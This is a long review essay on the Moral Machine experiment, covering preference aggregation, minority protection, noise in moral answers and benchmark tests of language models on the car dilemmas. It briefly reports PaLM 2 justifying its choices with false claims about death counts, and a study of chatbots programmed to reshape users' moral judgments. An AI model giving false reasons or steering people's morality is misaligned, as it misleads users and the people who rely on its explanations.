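Philosophers have argued about moral principles for centuries without producing a specification that an engineer could program. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society can still settle on a workable approximation by combining people's opinions. The average may even be better than the individual judgments, because visitors who misread a picture or click too fast err in opposite directions, and over a million people the errors largely cancel.

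Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, not a habit that most people share. When Bigman and Gray gave people only two options, most of those who would have preferred equal treatment saved the women. A model trained on such answers would learn a weight for being female that few of the voters would endorse.

Noothigattu and colleagues would also have the car consult the system only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law had not settled the matter. They hope to add legal and ethical principles over time, using the voters' choice as a fallback for cases the principles leave open. They accept that the features are open to dispute, since many people would object to counting gender or profession, and that the data contain nothing about probabilities or degrees of injury. Disputed features are easy to remove from a model with explicit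 weights. In the model of Kim and colleagues, for example, a regulator could set the weight for gender to zero, which would be much harder in a system without separate weights.

The approach has worked better outside the Moral Machine. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisation should receive each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and models learned from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew the problem and would be affected by the results, and the questions closely resembled the decisions the system had to make. Moral Machine visitors had none of these advantages, so the project supports the method of learning and voting but does little to support the car data.

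### When the average overrides a minority

The voting system turns the preferences described in *The Moral Machine experiment* into decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to that step. It argues that because people's preferences are facts, no way of combining them can show what a car ought to do. If a culture placed less value on an ethnic minority, such a system would build that prejudice into its cars.

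Putting the law first is a partial answer. A legislature can forbid a car to use ethnicity in its decisions, but this protects only the minorities that the law already covers. A homeless person would be protected only if someone had thought to remove the weight given to homelessness.

A minority may also hold different views. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often such a group gets its way when a program averages weights. They assumed a population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. A group's weights can be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows how the group trades off the features. They gave all the arrows the same length and assumed that dilemmas come evenly from every direction. The share of dilemmas on which the two groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

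The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority wins the disputed cases that fall between the majority's arrow and the average. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and the arrows are an angle φ apart, then the average lies at an angle δ from the majority, where

tan δ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins δ ÷ φ of the disputes. For a minority of 25%, this gives the following results.

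| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 24.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 20.5% |
| 150° | 83% | 8.8% |

When the groups disagree only mildly, the minority has almost its proportional share of influence on the average. That share shrinks as the groups' views move further apart, so averaging serves a minority worst when it has the most at stake.

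The results are starker if groups can misreport their views, which they might do once they knew that the answers would steer cars. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that puts the average exactly on its own arrow. If a quarter of the population pulls the average sideways as hard as it can, the other three quarters can cancel the pull by leaning a third as far the other way. They also looked for equilibria, pairs of reports that neither group would gain by changing alone. Wherever an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute. None exists when the groups are almost directly opposed, and the closer the groups are in size, the less opposed they need to be for this to happen. With a minority of 25%, they would have to disagree on about nine dilemmas in ten before there was no equilibrium.

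Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to misreport, because no car was going to follow their answers. The finding about honest voters is also less damaging than it looks, since a separate majority vote on each dilemma would give a united minority of 25% nothing. Averaging doesn't always work against minorities, either. Clara outvoted Anna and Boris because her weights were larger, which can't happen when all the arrows have the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues didn't limit the weights in this way, so a minority in their system might get more or less than its share, depending partly on how consistently its members clicked.

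A program could take the median of each weight instead of the average, which removes the incentive for one person to exaggerate. With two uniform groups, though, the median is always the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even when everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider following the preferences of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and a minority of 25% gets its way 25% of the time. Critics say it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody who isn't drawn. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the voting system with a notion of dominance based on majority preference, which selects the same option as the original. It finds that very few voting rules resist manipulation if voters may hold any preferences. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules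 won't be enough, and that people who disagree may also need ways to talk to each other.

### Protecting individuals from the average

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to keep averaging people's weights while limiting the harm this does. One of them, Ariel Procaccia, also worked on the original voting system. They describe a system by its impact, which measures how far its decisions favour each feature, compared with choosing at random, over all the cases it will face. A person's welfare under the system is the sum, over all features, of the person's weight on the feature multiplied by the system's impact on it. Following the average weights then gives the highest total welfare, which is a justification for averaging, provided that everybody's weights are on a common scale.

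One way to limit harm is to maximize total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. With the floor at zero, nobody would be worse off than if the system tossed a coin. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. But if two people want exactly opposite things, a floor of zero means the system can only toss a coin on the questions where they disagree.

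They also found a less arbitrary alternative to picking one person by lottery to rule over every decision. A single fixed model can give answers at random with the right odds, and on average each person fares as well as under the lottery. This can work badly when a few people care intensely about something and most people care slightly about the opposite, because the lottery usually follows the majority. The same analysis shows that training a chatbot on pooled human ratings is in effect a hidden vote among the raters.

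Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these methods on Moral Machine answers and on choices about kidney allocation, food donations and chatbot responses. People differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences about kidneys and food, but they wanted different things in the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Part of that disagreement may be error, since each person's weights were estimated only from their own answers. The lottery still lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. The chatbot data showed the effect of the floors most clearly. The average, the standard training method and the lottery each left some people worse off than random choices would have. The floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, because satisfying a few people with unusual preferences made everybody else worse off.

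### Countries as voters

A car sold worldwide would need a policy that many countries could accept, even if none of them thought it the best. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, asked which policies a society should consent to, and used the Moral Machine as one of five tests. They treated 137 countries as voters and fitted 24 weights to each country's answers. They then held 60 elections, each with 100 candidate policies made up of 24 randomly drawn weights apiece. In half of the elections, a country approved of the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored best by its own weights. In the other half, it approved of any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas it had a strong opinion about.

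Dong and colleagues would withhold consent from a policy that too few voters approve, that disproportionately burdens a minority, or that is clearly worse than another available policy. Each of the 60 elections had at least one policy that every country approved. If the countries' preferences had been unrelated, it would have been almost impossible for any policy to rank in the top 20% in all 137 countries.

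A rule that only protected minorities, by letting a group veto a share of the policies in proportion to its size, did badly. In every election it let through policies that most countries rejected, and in a typical election 28% of countries approved of the least popular one. In these elections, requiring majority approval never let through a policy that such a veto would have blocked, but it did in 37 of 60 elections built from a survey about kidneys. A rule that combined all three reasons for refusing consent admitted only policies with unanimous approval.

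The researchers derived each country's approvals from the weights, without asking its government or public. Random policies also make for a weak test. About half of them put a negative value on any given feature, so some of the agreement may come from rejecting policies that nobody would propose. An election between a car that spares the young and one that ignores age would be a harder test.

The countries' unanimity is compatible with the disagreement that Wojtowicz and colleagues found between individuals on the same website, because fitting one set of weights to a whole country averages its visitors' judgments before the vote. All 137 countries could approve a policy that a large minority in each would reject.

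## Whether the answers are principles, mental shortcuts or noise

A visitor who spares a girl rather than an elderly woman may believe that the girl has more life to lose. The visitor may instead have felt protective of the child and clicked before thinking about years of life. Or the visitor may have no settled view and would have clicked the other picture a day later. The click counts the same toward the AMCE in all three cases. But a carmaker has some reason to respect a principle, less to respect a moral heuristic that the visitor might reject after a minute's thought, and none to respect noise.

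To tell whether an answer comes from a principle, a mental shortcut or noise, researchers can ask the question again with a change that should not matter, ask the same people again later, or give them time and reasons to reconsider. The results should differ depending on the source.

| Source of the answer | After an irrelevant change | On a second asking | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |
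| Moral heuristic | may change | stays the same | may change |
| Noise | varies | varies | varies |

The tests are imperfect, partly because people disagree about which changes are irrelevant. Whether the car must swerve matters to somebody who thinks killing is worse than letting die, but not to somebody who only counts deaths. A person can also think a heuristic over and keep it. The Moral Machine could not be used for the second test, because visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice. The evidence therefore comes from patterns in the data and from smaller experiments elsewhere.

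### Six patterns with two explanations each

| Pattern | A principle that could justify it | A shortcut that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course | Killing is worse than letting die | Omission bias |
| Sparing more people | Every life counts equally, so more lives count for more | Picking the bigger cluster of figures |
| Sparing the young | They have more years of life left | A protective reaction to children |
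| Sparing legal crossers | People who knowingly break a safety rule accept some of the risk | An urge to punish rule-breakers |
| Sparing higher status | Some people's work benefits many others | Treating success as a sign of worth |
| Sparing humans over pets | Humans have a moral standing that animals lack | Siding with one's own kind |

The preference for inaction looks small in the worldwide average, but it varies greatly between kinds of dilemma. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) lists how Moral Machine visitors answered particular dilemmas between pedestrians. The table uses its figures for dilemmas with no crossing signal and one character on each side.

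| Choice | Share sparing the first character when the car is heading for them | Share when the car is heading for the second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or dog | 79% | 83% | 4 points |
| Girl or elderly woman | 84% | 93% | 9 points |
| Woman or man | 51% | 81% | 30 points |
| Male athlete or large man | 45% | 82% | 37 points |

The car's course hardly mattered when a man faced a dog, but it mattered a great deal when an athlete faced a large man. Part of the difference arises because a share already near 80% or 90% has less room to move. But if visitors had given the car's course the same weight everywhere as in the choice between a woman and a man, it would have shifted the share for the man and the dog by about 22 points under the usual S-shaped curve. Most visitors seem to have used inaction as a tie-break when they saw little else to decide by, which one would not expect of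 a principle about killing.

An experiment with a stronger competing consideration found no effect of the car's original course. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, by Darius-Aurel Frank and three colleagues, describes seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine. In one, the car would kill a pedestrian unless it swerved into a barrier and killed its passenger. In the next, it was heading for the barrier instead. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study.

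Saving the greater number has a better claim to be a principle. Some egalitarian philosophers hold that one should toss a coin between saving five people and saving one, though they admit that this sounds wrong. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, put that case to members of the public as a choice of where to send a lifeboat, and the overwhelming majority sent it to the larger group. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. In a laboratory study by Frank and colleagues, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 2.2 times higher with two passengers in the car than with one, and 4.6 times higher with four. If people had merely picked the bigger group, the size of the difference would not have mattered, except that a larger difference is easier to notice.

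The two explanations of the age preference predict different choices between adults. If years of life matter, people should prefer a woman of thirty to a woman of seventy, who has perhaps forty fewer years left, and prefer a girl by a wider margin. A protective reaction to children should have no effect when both pedestrians are adults. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the study of pedestrian dilemmas, reports that 74% of visitors swerved to save an adult woman when doing so would kill an elderly one, and 84% swerved to save a girl in the same position. So most of the preference appeared without a child, in the order that years of life would predict. A low regard for old people would predict the same order, and the site's characters had no stated ages that could separate the two.

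Frank and colleagues also tested whether people who had children aged nine or younger reacted more strongly to a child in the car. They found no significant difference, but the margin of error was wide.

The preference for sparing higher-status people is the hardest pattern to defend as a principle. The published estimate leaves out doctors, the obvious example of people whose work benefits others, and status is where the slider answers contradicted the choices in the dilemmas.

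### Finding missing rules with a neural network

The patterns also interact, and it is hard to guess which combinations matter. With forty million answers, nearly every combination is statistically significant, even when its effect is trivial. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a short list of rules that a psychologist could read, and they used a neural network to find where their list was incomplete.

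They took the 15,226,477 answers in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and fitted three simple models, each with a single set of weights for all visitors:

- The *utilitarian* model gives each of the twenty characters a value and adds up the values on each side, much as Kim and colleagues' model does with abstract features.
- The *deontological* model, named after the view that morality consists of duties, ignores who the characters are. It has two rules, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving and a penalty for a side that is crossing illegally.
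- The *hybrid* model combines the two and has 22 weights.

The neural network had 42 inputs: twenty for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the side the car was heading for and one for the crossing signal. One signal input was enough because the other side always had the opposite signal. The network had more than 3,000 adjustable parameters and could combine the inputs in any way that improved its predictions. Agrawal and colleagues trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The simple models predicted better with little data, but the network overtook them at around 100,000 answers.

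The simple hybrid model had the same information as the network, so it lacked a rule wherever the network predicted clearly better. In one dilemma from the earlier version, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, while a cat crosses legally on the other side. In that dilemma, 78% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because it added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a pregnant woman and a cat. Visitors evidently did not add the factors this way. When a dilemma set humans against animals, they saved the humans and paid much less attention to the signal and the car's course.

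Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours humans over animals. A similar group of errors led them to add a rule that favours the young over the old. In a choice between a man and a boy, with the car heading for the man, the simple model predicted that 42% of visitors would save the man, but only 11% did. Species and age were two of the six dimensions the site used to build its dilemmas. The site never told visitors about the dimensions, but their answers suggested that they noticed them, so the researchers added rules for the other four. In later rounds they compared further groups, such as doctors with other people, and then let each rule vary with the signal and the car's course.

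| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six dimensions | 76.0% |
| With further group comparisons | 76.4% |
| With rules that depend on signal or course | 76.4% |
| With rules that depend on both | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final model matched the network and remained readable, though it has well over a hundred weights. The last row shows roughly the best any model of this kind could do. Predicting the most common answer to each dilemma in the data still misses about one answer in five, because visitors who faced the same dilemma disagreed. Some of those visitors held different views and some may have answered at random, but the error rate doesn't show how many did each.

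Agrawal and colleagues call their added rules deontological principles. A rule that puts humans first and mostly disregards the other circumstances fits that description, but it also fits that of a moral heuristic. According to the model, visitors answered as if they followed such a rule, but its predictions would be just as accurate if the rule were a reflex.

### The 649 people who saved the animals

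Researchers usually improve a model by looking for the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from people's answers. In the Moral Machine data, the largest such error involved a car heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill the four humans. The hybrid model had predicted that 11.5% would do so, and the network 16.8%.

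To check whether the model or the data was wrong about the startling dilemma, Agrawal and colleagues looked up every dilemma of the same type, with the same kinds of people in the car's path, an equal number of animals on the other side, no signal and at least fifty answers. In forty-four of the forty-five they found, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans. The only exception was the startling dilemma itself, so they concluded that its data were noise and that the model should not be changed to fit them.

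In a milder case, a car was heading for an elderly woman and a pregnant woman, both crossing illegally, and could hit a dog and a cat instead. Only 5.1% of 924 respondents chose to kill the women, while the network had predicted 25.8%. In twelve similar dilemmas, the share ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%.

Their general warning is that the biggest errors in a large data set are often the least informative. If answers consist of people's true tendency plus noise, then

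average squared error against the data = average squared error against the true tendency + variance of the noise

Noise makes some of a simple model's errors look huge, and the largest of these chance errors become more extreme as the number of dilemmas grows. Agrawal and colleagues propose comparing the simple model with a neural network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The network learns from all similar dilemmas, so one odd result barely changes its predictions. This helps only once there is enough data for the network's own errors to be smaller than the noise.

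"Noise", however, can mean sampling error, careless answers or faulty data. If the true share was about 17%, a sample of 649 independent visitors would typically miss it by one or two percentage points, but the 99.4% result is about 82 points off. Hesitant or careless visitors could not have produced it, because random clicking gives about 50%. A fault in the records, or a program that submitted the same answer hundreds of times, seems more likely.

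### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

The search for missing rules also turned up three unexpected patterns. Because any search of a large data set will find some patterns that mean nothing, Agrawal and colleagues registered predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Mechanical Turk for 50 cents each. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas made with the Moral Machine's design tool.

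One prediction was that people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans. In dilemmas with no traffic signal, where the car was heading for a human and could hit a dog instead, 85% of the new participants saved an ordinary man and 68% saved a criminal. Moral Machine visitors had saved the man 79% of the time and the criminal 44%. In all eighteen comparisons, the criminal was saved significantly less often than the man, the old man and the homeless man. If people spared humans because every human outranks an animal, criminals would get the same protection. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the result as dehumanisation, in which a person loses the standing that others have, though they think retribution also plays a part.

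Moral Machine visitors saved a girl over an elderly woman 66% of the time when the girl was crossing illegally in front of the car. The share fell to 53% when each had an adult woman beside her. When the girl's side was crossing legally, adding the adults made almost no difference (89% without them, 87% with them). The researchers compare this with the age of responsibility in criminal law, which excuses children who do not know that they are doing wrong. An adult who leads a child across illegally has knowingly given up some protection, while a child alone has not. That distinction fits a principle about accepting risk better than an urge to punish.

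The researchers predicted a difference in four of the new experiment's comparisons and no difference in eight, and were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. The direction of the differences is less clear. According to the text, children were penalised less for crossing illegally when they were alone than when they were with an adult, as on the website. But in the printed figures, participants saved an illegally crossing boy 64% of the time when he was alone and 71% when he was with an adult. The column headings may have been swapped. If they weren't, the experiment contradicts the pattern it was meant to confirm.

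The remaining effect is an asymmetry in how people assign responsibility. Without a signal, nobody can know whether a pedestrian is crossing illegally, so one would expect the share of people who save that pedestrian to be about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossers. When a woman was in the car's path, 55% saved her, close to the halfway point of 50%. For a man, the halfway point was 25%, but only 14% saved him. The same happened with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions held.

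Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to save the woman or the athlete and gave them the benefit of the doubt, while assuming that the man or the large person was at fault. Assigning blame this way is hard to defend as a principle about obeying the law. Some participants may also have let the car continue because they blamed whoever was in front of it, which complicates the earlier reading of inaction as a tie-break.

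### Pictures that people misread

A preference can also depend on details that ought not to matter. In one of the studies by Frank and colleagues, 302 people chose between killing a pedestrian and killing the only passenger of a self-driving car. Half saw the passenger in the front left seat, where a driver would sit, and half saw the passenger in the back. The picture showed no steering wheel, and participants were told that the car drove itself. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 18.4% sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front and 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. Among observers, the shares were 25.5% and 28.8%. The researchers think people held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

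In another study, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light, the opposite of what a preference for sparing the law-abiding would produce. The researchers suspected that participants had taken the red light to be the car's, so they redrew the picture with a green light for the car and two red ones for pedestrians. In the next study, the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian who crossed on red were 3.6 times higher than otherwise. Participants thus favored the law-abiding when the picture was clearer, but a small ambiguity had been enough to reverse that preference.

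### Deciding quickly and deciding as a passenger

In the final study by Frank and colleagues, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 decisions. Some had five seconds for each dilemma and the rest had sixty. Everybody answered first as an observer, and then as a passenger and as a pedestrian. The table shows the share of decisions to sacrifice the pedestrians.

| Point of view | Five seconds | Sixty seconds |
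|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

People protected pedestrians when they had little time, and observers came close to indifference when they had more. The researchers attribute the quick answers to a rule Americans learn as children, that drivers must not harm people on the road. Their online studies found the same pattern with time limits of five and thirty seconds. In the first online study, 21.5% of hurried participants and 36.5% of unhurried ones sacrificed the pedestrian. That evidence is weaker, because the researchers dropped about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly or too quickly, and people who naturally deliberate may hold different views. The Moral Machine set no time limit, so the weak preference for pedestrians in its data may partly reflect how fast visitors answered.

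Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied participants' point of view in four experiments and found that it strongly affected their choices. People protected themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side, though less so as more lives were at stake. A further experiment found no sign that participants were shaping their answers to look good.

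Moral Machine visitors all answered as observers, a position that may not be neutral. In the online studies by Frank and colleagues, observers answered much like passengers and significantly differently from pedestrians. Most of the participants used cars often, and the observers may have imagined themselves in the car without being told to.

A stricter way to remove self-interest is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up a proposal to have people choose principles for artificial intelligence this way, since the public can examine a stated principle more easily than thousands of separate choices. *Moral Decision Making* considers the veil alongside the finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that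 people do not want to own the car they judge most moral.

Behind a veil of ignorance, someone in a Moral Machine dilemma might know only that they are one of six people, five on one side and one on the other. They have a five-in-six chance of being in the larger group and would want the car to save it. If the choice is between a girl and an elderly woman, they have an even chance of being either, and saving the girl protects more years of life. If it is between a woman and a man, the veil gives no reason to prefer either. On this reasoning, head count and years of life look like principles, and the preference for women does not. But this argument is about what a self-interested person should choose, and people asked to imagine the veil may choose differently. Philosophers also disagree about which choices the veil supports, and many think it favours whoever is worst off.

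### Asking the same people again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people judge the same trolley-like sacrifices three times, six to eight days apart. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched between saying that somebody should and should not make the sacrifice, according to the summary in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024).

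Boerstler and colleagues used a test closer to the Moral Machine's format, a choice between two people with different features. They asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered sixty such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

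When almost everybody agreed on a patient, participants repeated their own answers more than 99% of the time. On the three contested questions they departed from their usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer. These changes seem to have come mostly from close calls rather than carelessness. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 on one question), and they were least stable when a model of their own choices scored the two patients nearly equally.

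This kind of noise makes a preference look weaker than it is. If people click against their own view a fraction *e* of the time, in either direction, then

measured AMCE = AMCE of their settled views × (1 − 2*e*)

If visitors answered the age dilemmas as inconsistently as the contested kidney questions, with *e* at 0.14, the measured 0.49 would correspond to a settled preference of about 0.68. Nobody has measured *e* for the car dilemmas, and it probably differs between easy and hard ones. But random errors push every result towards an even split, so they cannot create a preference for the young where none exists.

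People may also change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) can help separate this from noise because it asks six kidney questions twice in each session, over up to five sessions. It analyses the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Someone who gives both answers in one session is probably wavering, while someone who is consistent on each day but differs between days may have changed their mind.

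*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines how talking to a chatbot changes people's moral judgments. In its first study, 124 people answered a set of dilemmas alone and, a week later, discussed twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to favour either duties or the best overall outcome. The researchers tested the participants again two weeks after the discussion. The paper concludes that such chatbots reshape human morality. If a conversation can shift a person's answers, a person may repeat an answer for weeks without having examined it, so stability alone does not show that an answer rests on a principle.

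### Why more answers do not help

Awad and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0008 for the age effect, based on 35.2 million answers. The standard error estimates how far the result would typically move if the site had recruited a different set of visitors in the same way. It shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers would cut it to about 0.00008.

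The standard error doesn't measure the effect of habits that most people share, and averaging doesn't remove it. If a protective reaction to children added 0.10 to everybody's preference for the young, beyond what they would endorse on reflection, the average would include that extra 0.10 however many people answered, and the tiny standard error would make it look more certain.

A neural network cannot remove a reaction that visitors share either. Agrawal and colleagues could discard the answers of the 649 because the network had learned from forty-four similar dilemmas in which visitors saved the humans. A shared reaction would appear in all forty-five, and the network would learn it as part of what people think. To detect it, researchers have to change something they believe should not matter and see whether the answers change. One such test, which moved a passenger from the front seat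 to the back, used 302 people.

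## Whether predicting the answers amounts to learning values

A pollster can predict an election accurately without sharing any voter's views. Similarly, the models that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine answers estimate how likely visitors are to spare one side. Since 2023, researchers have also put the site's dilemmas to language models such as ChatGPT and measured how closely their choices resemble the visitors'. Several of these researchers call the resemblance alignment, the usual term for making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Whether the term fits depends on how the measure works and what the human averages contain.

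### From a survey of people to a test of chatbots

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta. He generated 50,000 dilemmas with a program that followed the site's rules. The models accepted only text, so he described in words who would die, who would survive and who was crossing on red, and asked the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 judged only 10,000 dilemmas because of the cost, and 10,000 became the usual number in later tests.

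From each model's choices Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs, using the code that Awad and colleagues had published. He then took the Euclidean distance between the model's nine numbers and the visitors' nine, which is Pythagoras' theorem with nine sides instead of two:

*D* = √ Σ*k* [ AMCE*k*(model) − AMCE*k*(people) ]²

The table covers three factors for GPT-4, using rounded values from a later study. A negative AMCE means the model favoured the other side, in this case the less fit.

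| Visitors favoured | People | GPT-4 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.34, and the square root of that sum is 0.58. GPT-4 also differed from people by about 0.3 each on species, number and law, which brings the distance to about 0.78. The published distances for the GPT-4 models run from 0.6 to 0.8.

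In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers closest to the visitors' and PaLM 2 gave answers furthest from them. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often replied that its choice would result in fewer deaths, although the choice killed more people. It gave the same reason in fitness dilemmas, where both groups were the same size. The distance between a model's answers and the visitors' doesn't depend on the model's reasons, so a model could match the human average while justifying its choices with false statements.

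### What improves with size

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones were generally closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of those with 1 to 8 billion had 1.2 to 1.6. The median was 0.9 for commercial models and also 0.9 for freely available models with more than 10 billion parameters.

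Newer versions were not reliably closer to people's answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, and GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4. Some updates reversed a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers with an AMCE of 0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. The human figure is 0.1 in favour of pedestrians.

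Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then fitted a curve to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A model's distance from the visitors is proportional to its size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger is about a fifth closer to them. Size alone explains half of the variation between models. Release date made no detectable difference after he controlled for size, though 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

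One of his fitted equations, which uses only size, implies the following distances:

| Parameters | Distance from the visitors |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

For comparison, a model that tossed a coin would have nine AMCEs of 0, so its distance would be the square root of the sum of the squared human values, about 1.1. On this trend, a model with 10 billion parameters is no closer to the visitors than the coin-tossing model, and smaller models are further away. Increasing the size a hundredfold from there reduces the distance by only about a third.

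Models that write out intermediate steps before answering also came closer to people's answers, especially small models. By Takemoto's coefficients, their distance is about 30% smaller at 1 billion parameters and 9% smaller at 100 billion. Working through the steps may simply help a small model keep track of who dies, which PaLM 2 often failed to do.

### Where the models depart from people

Most of the models bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested shared the visitors' preference for saving humans and larger groups. The large commercial models often showed these preferences much more strongly. GPT-4's AMCEs for species and number were both above 0.9, against about 0.6 for visitors. Many models also favoured women, pedestrians and the law-abiding more strongly than visitors did, while GPT-4o gave less weight to youth (0.2 against 0.5). Unlike visitors, models often favoured large people over fit ones.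 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured people of lower status, with an AMCE of about −0.3 against 0.3 for visitors.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models may have extracted principles such as "women and children first" from their training text and applied them too rigidly. The averaging could also produce the gap without any such principle. If the human AMCE of 0.49 for age arose because 74.5% of visitors always spared the young, a model that always gave the majority's answer would have an AMCE of 1 and would miss the human figure by 0.51. A coin-tossing model would miss it by 0.49. The model that follows the majority predicts about three answers in four and the coin only half of them, yet the coin is slightly closer on this measure.

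A model therefore scores better on this distance the more closely it reproduces how divided people are. That is useful for simulating a population but odd for judging a car, because a car would get a perfect score by choosing at random, with a three-in-four chance of sparing the young, which hardly any visitor can have wanted.

### Labels and refusals

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the 2023 test on Llama 2 and got nearly identical results. When they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its preferences reversed.

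They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two labels. This can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1", and the old die in Case 1 in 60% of the age dilemmas. The young then survive in 60% of them and the old in 40%, which gives an AMCE of 0.2, although age had no influence on the answers. When Oh and Demberg generated balanced dilemmas, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several factors. Small changes in wording shifted the preferences of every model they tested.

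They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments are invalid. That conclusion is broader than their most detailed evidence supports, since that evidence comes from one small 2023 model. In a 2026 paper, Takemoto accepts that other prompts might change the numbers but expects the trend to keep the same direction. Testing a model on every dilemma with the options in both orders and under several labels would show how much of the distance comes from the wording.

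Some models refused to choose. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 almost never gave a usable answer, so Takemoto left it out. Oh and Demberg quote a refusal that objects that both cases "involve the death of people", and they consider this a good response in principle. The analysis still excludes it, just as the human data exclude visitors who closed the website in protest.

### A small model trained on the answers

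A language model answers the dilemmas using what it learned from other text. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) instead trained a network directly on Moral Machine answers and kept it small enough to inspect, with 104,000 parameters. It correctly predicted 77% of the answers to dilemmas it had not been trained on, which is about as accurate as Agrawal and colleagues' neural network was on a different selection of the data.

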